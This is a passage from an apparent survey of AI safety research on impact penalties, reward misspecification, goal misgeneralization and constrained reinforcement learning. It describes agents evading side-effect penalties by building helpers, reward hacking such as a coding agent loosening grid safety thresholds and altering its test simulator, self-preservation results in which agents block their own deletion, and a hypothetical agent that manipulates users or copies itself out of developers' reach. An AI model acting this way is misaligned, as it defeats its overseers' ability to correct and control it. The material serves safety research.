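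The virus is a thought experiment, and the evidence on how strongly agents seek power is mixed. Turner and others have proved theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power, but Turner acknowledges that his theorems apply only to optimal policies in fully observable worlds. A household robot doesn't have an optimal policy or a full view of its world. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such theorems, including Turner's.

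Experiments with language models suggest the opposite. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested 15 models as agents and found self-preservation in all of them, most often (in 69% of cases) when they had to give up access or computing power. In a separate set of 12 high-pressure scenarios, agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes where they faced permanent deletion and 12% where they faced restriction. These models may have picked up the tendency from human writing, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has learned only by RL.

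### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong, also an AI safety researcher, found a loophole that none of Turner's revisions closed. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he considers a robot that earns a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to step on a red button, which is 8 moves from the start. The penalty applies whenever the robot becomes better able to reach the red button than if it had stayed where it was. To avoid it, the robot must stay at least 8 moves from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes 9 moves but passes too close to the red one, and the detour takes 28.

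The robot can also assemble a helper from parts lying beside it. If this takes 5 turns and the discount factor is 0.97, its options are:

| Plan | Turns | Discounted reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short route | 9 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Take the detour | 28 | 0.43 | None |
| Build a helper that takes the short route | 14 | 0.65 | None |

The first robot avoids the penalty by using the helper, because the formula measures only what the first robot could do. Even when the helper is one step from the red button, the first robot is 8 steps away. This works only if the first robot can't give the helper orders, since otherwise it could tell the helper to press the button. The first robot therefore programs the helper to pursue the first robot's goal, then gives up control of it.

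With this baseline, the helper still has to avoid pressing the red button. The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced to prevent offsetting, is weaker. It gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing, so Armstrong's robot can incur one only by building the helper. The robot programs the helper to wait two turns and then pursue the robot's goal. During those two turns, the robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so switching the helper on incurs no penalty. The robot then stands idle forever while the helper acts without restriction.

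Extending the penalty to helpers would require defining "helper". A boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button does the same job as a helper, but it makes little sense to ask what else the boulder could have done. The agent may not even need a second machine, because if it first disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button without ever being able to reach it.

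Penalties on losing ability are harder to evade. If the robot has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and the penalty counts that loss. Armstrong concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. Helpers therefore undermine the part of AUP meant to limit power but leave relative reachability largely intact.

Turner hoped that the own-reward version would close the loophole, because building a powerful helper should raise the reward its maker can expect. Armstrong replied that the maker could avoid this by adjusting the timing. A helper finished on schedule would restrain its maker for one turn before starting to maximise reward, while a helper finished a turn late would start at once. Working on the helper and pausing would then lead to the same expected reward, so the formula would register no gain in power.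 Turner largely agreed, but argued that earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable design flaws. Armstrong answered that people had found ways around all the earlier impact measures.

Armstrong worked out these cases by hand rather than by training an agent, so they prove that the formula has a loophole but not that an agent would find it in training. An agent trained in worlds full of objects to combine would have more opportunities than most to discover what a helper can do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a partial solution, because separate overseers score each action and one of them might recognise a helper.

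### An agent that is already in charge

Suppose an agent has been running a city's power grid for a year, and the grid would collapse if it stopped. Almost every auxiliary goal needs electricity, so each routine adjustment leaves the agent far more able to achieve those goals than doing nothing would. AUP would therefore penalise it heavily for keeping the grid running. A version that penalised only losses would leave almost any action unpenalised, because almost any action would preserve more of the agent's abilities than a collapse, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of the car on a winding road.

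Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing is already unsafe in the first state. They suggest that experts could write a safe default policy as the baseline, but expect this to be slow and sometimes impossible. Turner thought that even a random action could serve as the baseline in the own-reward version, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent gain power, though on a power grid random actions would hardly be safer than doing nothing.

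Forecasts of delayed effects have a related problem. They leave the agent idle after a single action, so a robot deciding whether to jump can't count on being able to land properly. Lindner and colleagues also criticise Krakovna's remedy for offsetting, which was to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the result of its task lasts. An agent that still earns reward after finishing its task has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. These objections are thought experiments, but the problem with the car is clear without an experiment.

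### Air molecules and hurricanes

Random goals in a gridworld involve boxes and vases because the gridworld contains little else. Krakovna worried that in the real world, random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. The penalty would then depend mainly on things nobody cares about. Giving the agent coarser observations would remove some of this detail, but it might stop the agent from detecting poisonous gas in a room.

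Turner replied that AUP measures what the agent is able to do, so the content of the goals hardly matters. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, time and freedom of action, so a large gain in power should show up in almost all of them. The SafeLife experiments by Turner and colleagues give this some support, since one goal that nobody had chosen was enough to reduce side effects. However, SafeLife has no air, and its agents did worse with more goals. Turner also accepts that AUP misses some real damage, such as a vase the agent causes to break on the other side of the planet, because the agent's own options barely change.

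A side-effect penalty can work less well when the agent is better at prediction. Opening a window may change which storms form next month, and an agent that could foresee this would predict very different outcomes depending on whether it opened the window. Lindner and colleagues argue that such an agent would either do nothing or need a penalty so weak that it allowed real harm. If the designer tells the agent to ignore effects that are hard to predict, the agent has a reason to cause harm through those effects. Limiting its ability to predict would also limit its ability to avoid side effects. One proposal is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, so that random differences in the weather cancel out. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this proposal.

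Errors in the agent's model of the world can also distort the penalty. If the robot wrongly believes it can glue a vase back together, it will count breaking the vase as a small change. Greater capability should reduce such errors, because they also make the agent fail at its tasks. It does not help in the case of the helper, where the agent can escape because it understands the situation.

### Lowering the penalty without going too far

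Starting with a high penalty weight, $\lambda$, and lowering it until the agent does something useful is riskier with a highly capable agent, because its first mistake could leave no chance to correct it. Suppose the agent can choose a useful plan with a reward of 0.5 and an impact of 1, or a catastrophic plan with a reward of 0.8 and an impact of 10. It scores each plan as the reward minus $\lambda$ times the impact. The agent does nothing while $\lambda$ is above 0.5, chooses the useful plan when $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and about 0.033, and chooses the catastrophic plan when $\lambda$ is lower than that.

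A designer who starts with a weight of 10 and subtracts 1 each time will go straight from 1, where the agent does nothing, to 0, where it causes the catastrophe. Lindner and colleagues warn that any fixed step can miss the useful range. Halving the weight works here, reaching the useful plan at about 0.31. Turner proved more generally that if catastrophes have a large enough impact compared with reasonable plans, a designer who lowers the weight gradually will reach a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one. As a starting point, he suggested in 2018 measuring the impact of making a single paperclip and allowing the agent only small multiples of that. *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* reports experiments in simple test worlds that support raising the allowance step by step.

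The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the impact measure works. If the agent finds a loophole that lowers the measured impact of the catastrophe from 10 to 1.5, it will choose the catastrophe at every weight below about 0.53 and do nothing above that, so no weight leads to the useful plan. Methods that adjust the weight during use have improved since 2021, but the one in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* becomes stricter only after it has observed a loss, so it can't rule out a first disaster.

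### Can anyone measure impact without human values?

Turner originally hoped to measure impact without using any information about human values. Shah thinks that no measure can be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work, though he says he has not proved it. Krakovna largely agrees, and said in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that it was "probably not possible" to construct a useful measure that was also value-agnostic. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked what distinguishes an ordinary change in the weather from deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city, other than that people care about the hurricane.

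Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to show how a value-free penalty can go wrong. Suppose one reaction produces a tonne of toxic waste a day and another produces five tonnes of oxygen. If the penalty counts the mass of everything released, the agent chooses the toxic reaction whenever it runs the plant at all, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't help. AUP can do better if the auxiliary goals include clean water, but then somebody has to choose the goals. A value-free penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air as a by-product.

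The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Turner accepts that a measure needs information about values to decide whether running over two pigeons is worse than running over ten cats, but he maintains that stopping an agent from seizing power may not require such information. Krakovna asks only that a measure need less information about values than it would take to teach the agent everything people want. Some of that information is already in the environment, where an agent could learn it without asking anyone. For example, a house full of intact vases suggests that its occupants have taken care not to break them.

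### The cost of staying weak

In SafeLife, AUP usually reduced the agent's reward only slightly or not at all, but the tasks did not require the agent to gain lasting power, as some of the most valuable uses of a highly capable agent might. Turner points out that an AUP agent couldn't protect the world from somebody else's dangerous AI system, because that would require gaining power, which the penalty discourages even when the agent's aims are good.

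Developers would also have commercial reasons to weaken the penalty. Starting with a strict penalty and lowering it slowly takes training time, and a competitor can skip the procedure. Turner worried that the first developer to set the penalty too low, or to leave it out, could undo everyone else's caution. Limits on individual agents also might not prevent a gradual loss of human control as people come to rely on many of them. For these reasons, he wrote in 2020 that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and valued the research more for clarifying what power and impact are. Gridworld experiments can't test these predictions about how companies will behave.

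The conflict is especially direct for a superlearner. *Towards a New Impact Measure* treats a narrow improvement to an algorithm as low impact, but treats inventing a powerful, widely applicable algorithm as high impact, because that algorithm makes the agent better at almost everything. A penalty strict enough to stop a superlearner from gaining power would also penalise much of the learning it is supposed to do.

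## Does a flawed objective become more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable?

Designers write rewards, cost functions and side-effect penalties by hand or train networks to supply them, and they make mistakes either way. Greater capability could make a mistake matter less, since an agent that gets better at the stated objective often gets better at the intended one too. But it could also help the agent find high-scoring behaviour that the designer never considered. Both effects appeared in language models optimised against a reward model, whose true score rose at first and then fell.

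### Larger networks and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a flawed objective becomes more dangerous as agents in simulated worlds become more capable. For each task, they defined a true reward that measured what the designer wanted, then trained agents on a flawed proxy for it. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of travel time, or covered only part of the world, such as the traffic near one junction.

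The researchers varied capability mainly by enlarging the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how often the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Task | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving some of the cars on a motorway | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
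| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one motorway task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 27 metres a second, the average speed is 27. If it stays on the slip road, the others can drive at 30, and the average is 28.5, including the stationary car. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the traffic slightly, but agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and left the passengers stuck.

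Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. Developers who test a small agent before training a large one may be unable to predict it from the small agent's results. Comparing the two rewards may not help either, because in most of the tasks, behaviour that scored well on the proxy also tended to score well on the true reward, even for agents that exploited the difference.

Two of the five failures are disputable, and the motorway results are clearer evidence of harm. In the epidemic task, the proxy ignored the political effects of restrictions. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average strictness of the rules low, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions might cause unrest. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment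 too expensive for a patient who wanted the cheapest option, though many doctors would prefer it.

A flawed proxy can also be harmless. In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks still scored more points, because they flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did no worse under it, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

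The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who used such a detector during training would also give the agent a reason to find the detector's errors.

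### How much information does a safe objective need?

The worst result on the motorway was a few simulated cars stuck on a slip road. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when a flawed objective would lead to something much worse.

In the model, a true reward $r^*$ gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. An outcome can be an entire history of events. The designer can't write $r^*$ down exactly, so the agent receives a fixed proxy $\hat r$. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. A reward for copying a person's actions would not be consequentialist.

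The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is $V_0$, the highest expected true reward that a policy can get if it is chosen without knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. An untrained network controlling a humanoid robot is an example of such a policy. The robot falls over and lies there, so the world stays much as it was.

The second is $\bar V$, the best expected true reward that a fully informed agent would achieve if it maximised a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot that did everything it could to produce camera images that a random network scores highly might leave the world unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues assume that $\bar V$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

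Random behaviour is safe in this model because doing enormous harm takes knowledge and skill. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. But a highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. Reported outages would fall until there was a catastrophic blackout.

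The claim about random behaviour is less convincing when the agent already controls something dangerous. The untrained driving agents in Chirra and colleagues' tests were very dangerous. But the theorem concerns harm on a much larger scale than the crashes a random driver causes.

The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about $r^*$ that $\hat r$ must contain if the agent is to reach the safety threshold:

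$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

$I$ is measured in bits. $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best unrelated reward. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ respectively. Each outcome has an average chance, over all the worlds the agent might be in, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

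The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The proxy ranks all outcomes, and the agent in effect goes down the ranking until it reaches one it can achieve. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent will skip about a million impossible outcomes on average. The designer therefore has to make sure that an enormous number of highly ranked outcomes are safe, although the agent will bring about only one.

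If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. With $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is over 400 times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game, though a rich company could afford it. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

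That estimate depends on the strong assumption that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so an agent that learns a broken vase is bad learns nothing about a broken glass. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help, because if one outcome in a group is impossible, the similar ones probably are too. This is plausible for small groups, but less so if a network can learn a broad rule, such as leaving people alive and in control of their affairs, that rules out many kinds of disaster at once. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work.

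The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy, which real agents don't do. Marklund and colleagues say more work is needed on agents whose networks stay fixed after training, such as AdA. These agents may not explicitly pursue any objective once they are in use.

### Less capability, or more feedback

The paper gives two ways out. One is to limit the agent's capability, which the authors formalise by choosing a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

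$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

$P_0$ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. The paper proves that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero will do better than $V_0$, provided only that some policies in $P_0$ can turn out better than others. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law because too little optimisation is useless and too much is catastrophic.

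The result doesn't provide a way to find the right $\lambda$ or predict how large the improvement will be. If an agent starts from random movements and stays close to $P_0$, it may still do little more than fall over, with only slightly better results.

The other option is to keep updating the proxy while the agent acts. The designer can correct bad behaviour as it appears, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continual correction would avoid catastrophe.

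### When the reward is right and the agent learns something else

Even with a perfect reward, an agent can learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

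Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward is exactly what the designers want. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

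*CoinRun* (2023), a later study that followed the same training procedure, used 100,000 different levels and 200 million steps. This variety did not help, because going to the coin and going right earned the same reward in every level.

Adding a little of the right kind of variety to the training levels helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. The behavior was harder to correct in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large region during training.

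Other tests show how hard it is to guess what an agent has learned. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

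Different parts of a single agent can favor different behavior. The CoinRun agent has a policy network, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. In a test where the agent could pass through this wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far, away from the place the critic rated highest. A developer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behavior incorrectly.

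Goal misgeneralization requires a certain level of ability. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent without robust skills flounders in a new setting, which can cause accidents but little else. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that an incompetent one never would.

For a general agent, the obvious remedy is to vary the simulated worlds, as XLand does with its goals and layouts, but designers can separate only the features they think of, and some features may be common to every simulated world. If people in the simulator never get hurt when a robot bumps into them, varying the furniture will not teach the robot to avoid them. *CoinRun* describes another approach, an algorithm called ACE that kept learning in levels where the coin was in a different place and learned to pursue it without receiving any reward there. This is encouraging, but the choice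 between a coin and a wall is much simpler than the choices a general agent would face.

### Superhuman skill with simple weaknesses

Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently skilled agent would stop making such blunders, because the best programs are far stronger than people and mistakes reduce a player's chance of winning.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet they won more than 97% of games against it when it played at superhuman strength. The same programs lost to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by exploiting a kind of position that it misjudged, and human experts could learn to do the same.

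*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. One added examples of the known attack to KataGo's training, one alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds, and one replaced the type of neural network. The first two worked well against the attacks they had trained on, but none of the three withstood a newly trained attacker. New attackers beat the first defence in 91% of games, using about 6% of the defender's computing power, and the second in 81%, using less than 5%. Letting the defenders search further ahead made them harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness.

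Although a household robot faces no opponent itself, training in effect makes it an opponent of its own safeguards, because it is rewarded for any behaviour that the Blocker, the cost function or the reward model wrongly accepts. These safeguards are learned networks with much less training than KataGo. The Go results suggest that developers can't expect to find all of a network's errors by fixing each one as it appears, even when the rules are simple and the number of possible moves is limited.

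### Can the reward change as the agent learns?

Silver's answer to flawed rewards is to make them adjustable. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that an agent should learn from the measured consequences of its actions rather than from people's judgments of them in advance, because an agent that relied on those judgments could never discover a strategy that the judges undervalued. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can give better evidence of whether it was good than an expert who has only read the recipe.

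The proposed reward is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and a second level of training adjusts the network to improve those reports. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources.

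Silver and Sutton say this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also say that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. Experiments in the physical world take time, which they expect to slow progress, but this would limit an agent less if it did most of its learning in simulation.

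In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably come from RL agents of this kind, but argues that the proposed reward would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint-shaking machine. A more capable one could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. An agent rewarded for the user's result on a Spanish exam five years from now could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner.

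He doesn't think adjusting the mixture would help. If the network can combine a hundred signals, but maximising any combination leads to dangerous behaviour, users giving feedback are only choosing among dangerous options. Making the feedback itself the reward creates a similar problem, because the agent could get more reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving a good report.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether correction will keep working. Developers now train an agent, watch it, turn it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes accepts that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. But he argues that it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' corrections as another obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere the developers couldn't reach.

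The experiments support Silver and Sutton at low levels of ability. Fresh labels worked for Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents, but those agents could not influence the people who labelled their clips. No experiment shows at what level of ability correction would stop working. Pan and colleagues observed sudden changes, which is a reason not to count on a gradual warning.

Byrnes thinks a suitable reward and training environment probably exist, since some people are both highly capable and kind. He has worked on the problem for years and says no one, including him, has a good plan yet. He thinks rewarding only short-term results would reduce both the danger and the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

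### Does a trained agent want reward?

Many of these arguments assume that an agent will try to obtain as much reward as possible, which may not hold if, as Turner argues, reward only shapes the network during training. Rewarding the household robot for a cup in the dishwasher strengthens its habits of noticing cups, carrying them and opening the dishwasher door, but it need not make the robot want reward itself. On this view, the behaviour that would maximise a reward function is a poor guide to what the trained agent will do.

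CoinRun fits this description well, since the agent received rewards for coins and acquired a habit of going right. Byrnes also accepts that an agent's wants can differ from its reward. For example, people may avoid a rewarding drug because they don't want to become addicted. He sees this as a further reason for concern, because it makes an agent's aims harder to predict and might lead the agent to change its own reward.

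If Turner is right, the theorem on catastrophe may have little bearing on the agents that deep RL produces, since it assumes a perfect maximiser. But his view doesn't make flawed rewards safe. Training strengthened the motorway agents' habit of stopping on the slip road because it scored well, and larger networks were able to learn the habit without needing to want a high average speed. The Road Runner agent likewise began dying on purpose after it came across a way to die that earned reward.

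How far an agent's behaviour shifts towards such exploits probably depends on how long it keeps training on the reward. An agent with a fixed network keeps the habits it had when training ended, whereas a superlearner would keep trying new things under the same reward. Each time it came across an error in that reward, training would make it more likely to exploit the error again.

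## How much do today's versions of these methods depend on models trained on human text?

Researchers still use all four methods, but mostly on agents that start from models trained on human text and images. In the older experiments, programmers wrote the danger signal into a simulator or people supplied it by watching the agent. In many newer experiments, a pretrained model supplies part of that signal. An improvement may then come from a better algorithm or from what the pretrained model has learned about human concerns. Only a better algorithm would carry over directly to an agent that has learned without human text.

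### Cost limits for chatbots and robots

Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University, brought constrained RL to language models in 2023. People compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. One network learned to predict the helpfulness judgments and served as the reward model, and another learned to predict the harm judgments and served as the cost function. As in the Safety Gym experiments, an adjustable penalty kept expected cost below a limit. But here the cost came from human judgments, which a network pretrained on human text extended to new answers.

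SafeVLA applied the adjustable fine to robots in 2025. The robots' policies were vision-language-action models, meaning controllers built on a model pretrained on images and human text. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that such a fine limits only average cost and can make a robot timid everywhere. They train a safety critic that looks for the worst moment ahead instead of adding up costs. If $\ell(s)$ is a safety margin, positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the critic estimates

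$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t).$$

Suppose the margins along the best available path are 3, 1, −2 and 4. Ignoring the discount, the value is the lowest margin, −2, so the safe moments before and after cannot make up for the unsafe one. Training improves only task performance where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, and only safety everywhere else.

The margin comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model that the researchers leave unchanged. For a small wheeled robot, it scores each image on five criteria, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room left to manoeuvre. The researchers weight the scores by hand and convert the total into a margin, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. For household tasks, the criteria include fragile objects, so the model might recognise a vase without anyone building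 a vase detector. When a safe scene is scored as more dangerous than an unsafe one, a larger vision-language model generates a new criterion to tell them apart. This partly addresses hazards that nobody listed, which ordinary constrained RL has no way to do.

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA cut safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, although the reductions on their five simulated tasks average about 47%. The share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation rose from 37% to 50%.

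To find out what the vision-language model contributed, the researchers replaced its scores with a signal that only registered collisions and changed nothing else in the method.

| Task | Success, collision signal | Success, model's scores | Cost, collision signal | Cost, model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
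| Household fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

On two of the tasks, the robot was safer with the plain collision signal but much less useful. Tayal and Nambi explain that a signal that changes only on impact doesn't show how close the danger is, so training switches to safety too early. On these tasks, the pretrained model mainly helped the robot do its work. A simulated car did slightly better with the true distance to obstacles than with the model's scores, and a simulator can calculate that distance without any human text. Pretrained knowledge should matter most for hazards that no programmer has defined, but the tests could not measure this because they counted only hazards that the designers had defined.

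The algorithm itself contributes the switch between task and safety. With the same critic and scores, the wheeled robot had a success rate of 54% and a safety cost of 6.90 using the switch, compared with 33% and 7.80 using an ordinary adjustable penalty. An agent trained only by RL could also use the switch if the margin came from another source.

*SafeDojo* (2026) provides one such source. Its policy practises in a learned video simulator, where a small network predicts the probability that the robot arm will touch an obstacle. For each group of four tasks, this network learned from 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without. An adjustable penalty keeps the predicted risk low. When obstacles stood near the target object, SafeDojo's share of runs that completed the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. SafeDojo also had the best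 average results on five tasks with a real arm, and the researchers recorded no unsafe behaviour by the robot in them.

The danger signal here doesn't depend on language, but much of the rest of the system does. The policy began as a pretrained vision-language-action model already fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations, and the researchers adapted the simulator from an existing video generator. The results therefore don't show that the method could guide a policy that starts with random movements. The danger signal also covers only collisions, so it would miss other hazards, such as a robot leaving a gas hob on.

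Written rules can also supply the signal, even when the agent is a language model. In *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a program checks every command that an agent issues and penalises destructive ones, such as deleting a database. On a benchmark of computer tasks, agents trained with this penalty committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained only on whether they completed the task. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks. In another experiment, Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, and success fell to zero in every run because agents can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. This approach suits computer commands because a program can read them exactly, but it would be much harder to write a rule that recognises a cup standing too near the edge of a table.

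### A pretrained model that sets the tasks and marks the results

Christiano and colleagues' reward model learned from people's choices between short clips. In *SIMA 2*, Gemini models replace most of this human judgment. One uses the current view of the game to propose a task that the agent can probably manage. Another scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The SIMA Team used a small set of human comparisons to adjust the scoring instructions, which also cover whether the agent took unnecessary actions. This might discourage some side effects if they are visible in the video.

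The team tested this loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. At first, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. The same reward model provided both the training signal and the final scores, so some of this gain could be over-optimisation. In a separate, more convincing test, the agent trained on tasks that Gemini chose, and people then told it what to do in the game. It progressed much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour, though neither test measured harm.

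The algorithm would work with any source of scores. Gemini provides the knowledge of what the task means, such as what an extinguished campfire looks like. XLand uses formulas and the simulator's exact state instead, but this works only for relations that its programmers defined.

Without training on gameplay, two Gemini models succeeded at just 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks, so pretraining alone did not give them the ability to act. A general agent trained only by RL might instead be very good at moving objects but have no information about which ones people care about.

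### Staying close to a pretrained starting point

Developers who train language models by RL often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, measured by KL divergence. For a single choice between actions, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(a)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

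How well the penalty protects the vase depends on the starting policy. Suppose a faulty reward gives the route through the vase 2 points more than the route around it, and $\beta$ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of breaking the vase by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A robot that began by imitating careful people and broke the vase in 0.1% of its runs will end up breaking it in 0.7%. Under the same penalty, a robot that began by choosing between the two routes at random will end up breaking it in 88%.

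*SafeDojo* includes this penalty in its training formula but sets its weight to zero and limits only the size of each update. Many small updates can still move a policy far from where it started. The SIMA Team mixed the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on into the gameplay data to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Even so, after RL the agent scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science. No similar measurement shows how much of the agent's knowledge about human concerns survived.

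An agent without pretraining could stay close to a policy that learned caution in a simulator, like the fallback policy Wendl and colleagues used for their race car, but it would then share that policy's blind spots.

### Side-effect penalties with outside scorers

AUP penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve auxiliary goals. Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaces those abilities with scores from any set of outside overseers, which can be language models, simple programs or AUP's original calculations. If $q_i(s,a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for action $a$, and $a_0$ is a safe fallback action, the penalty is

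$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|.$$

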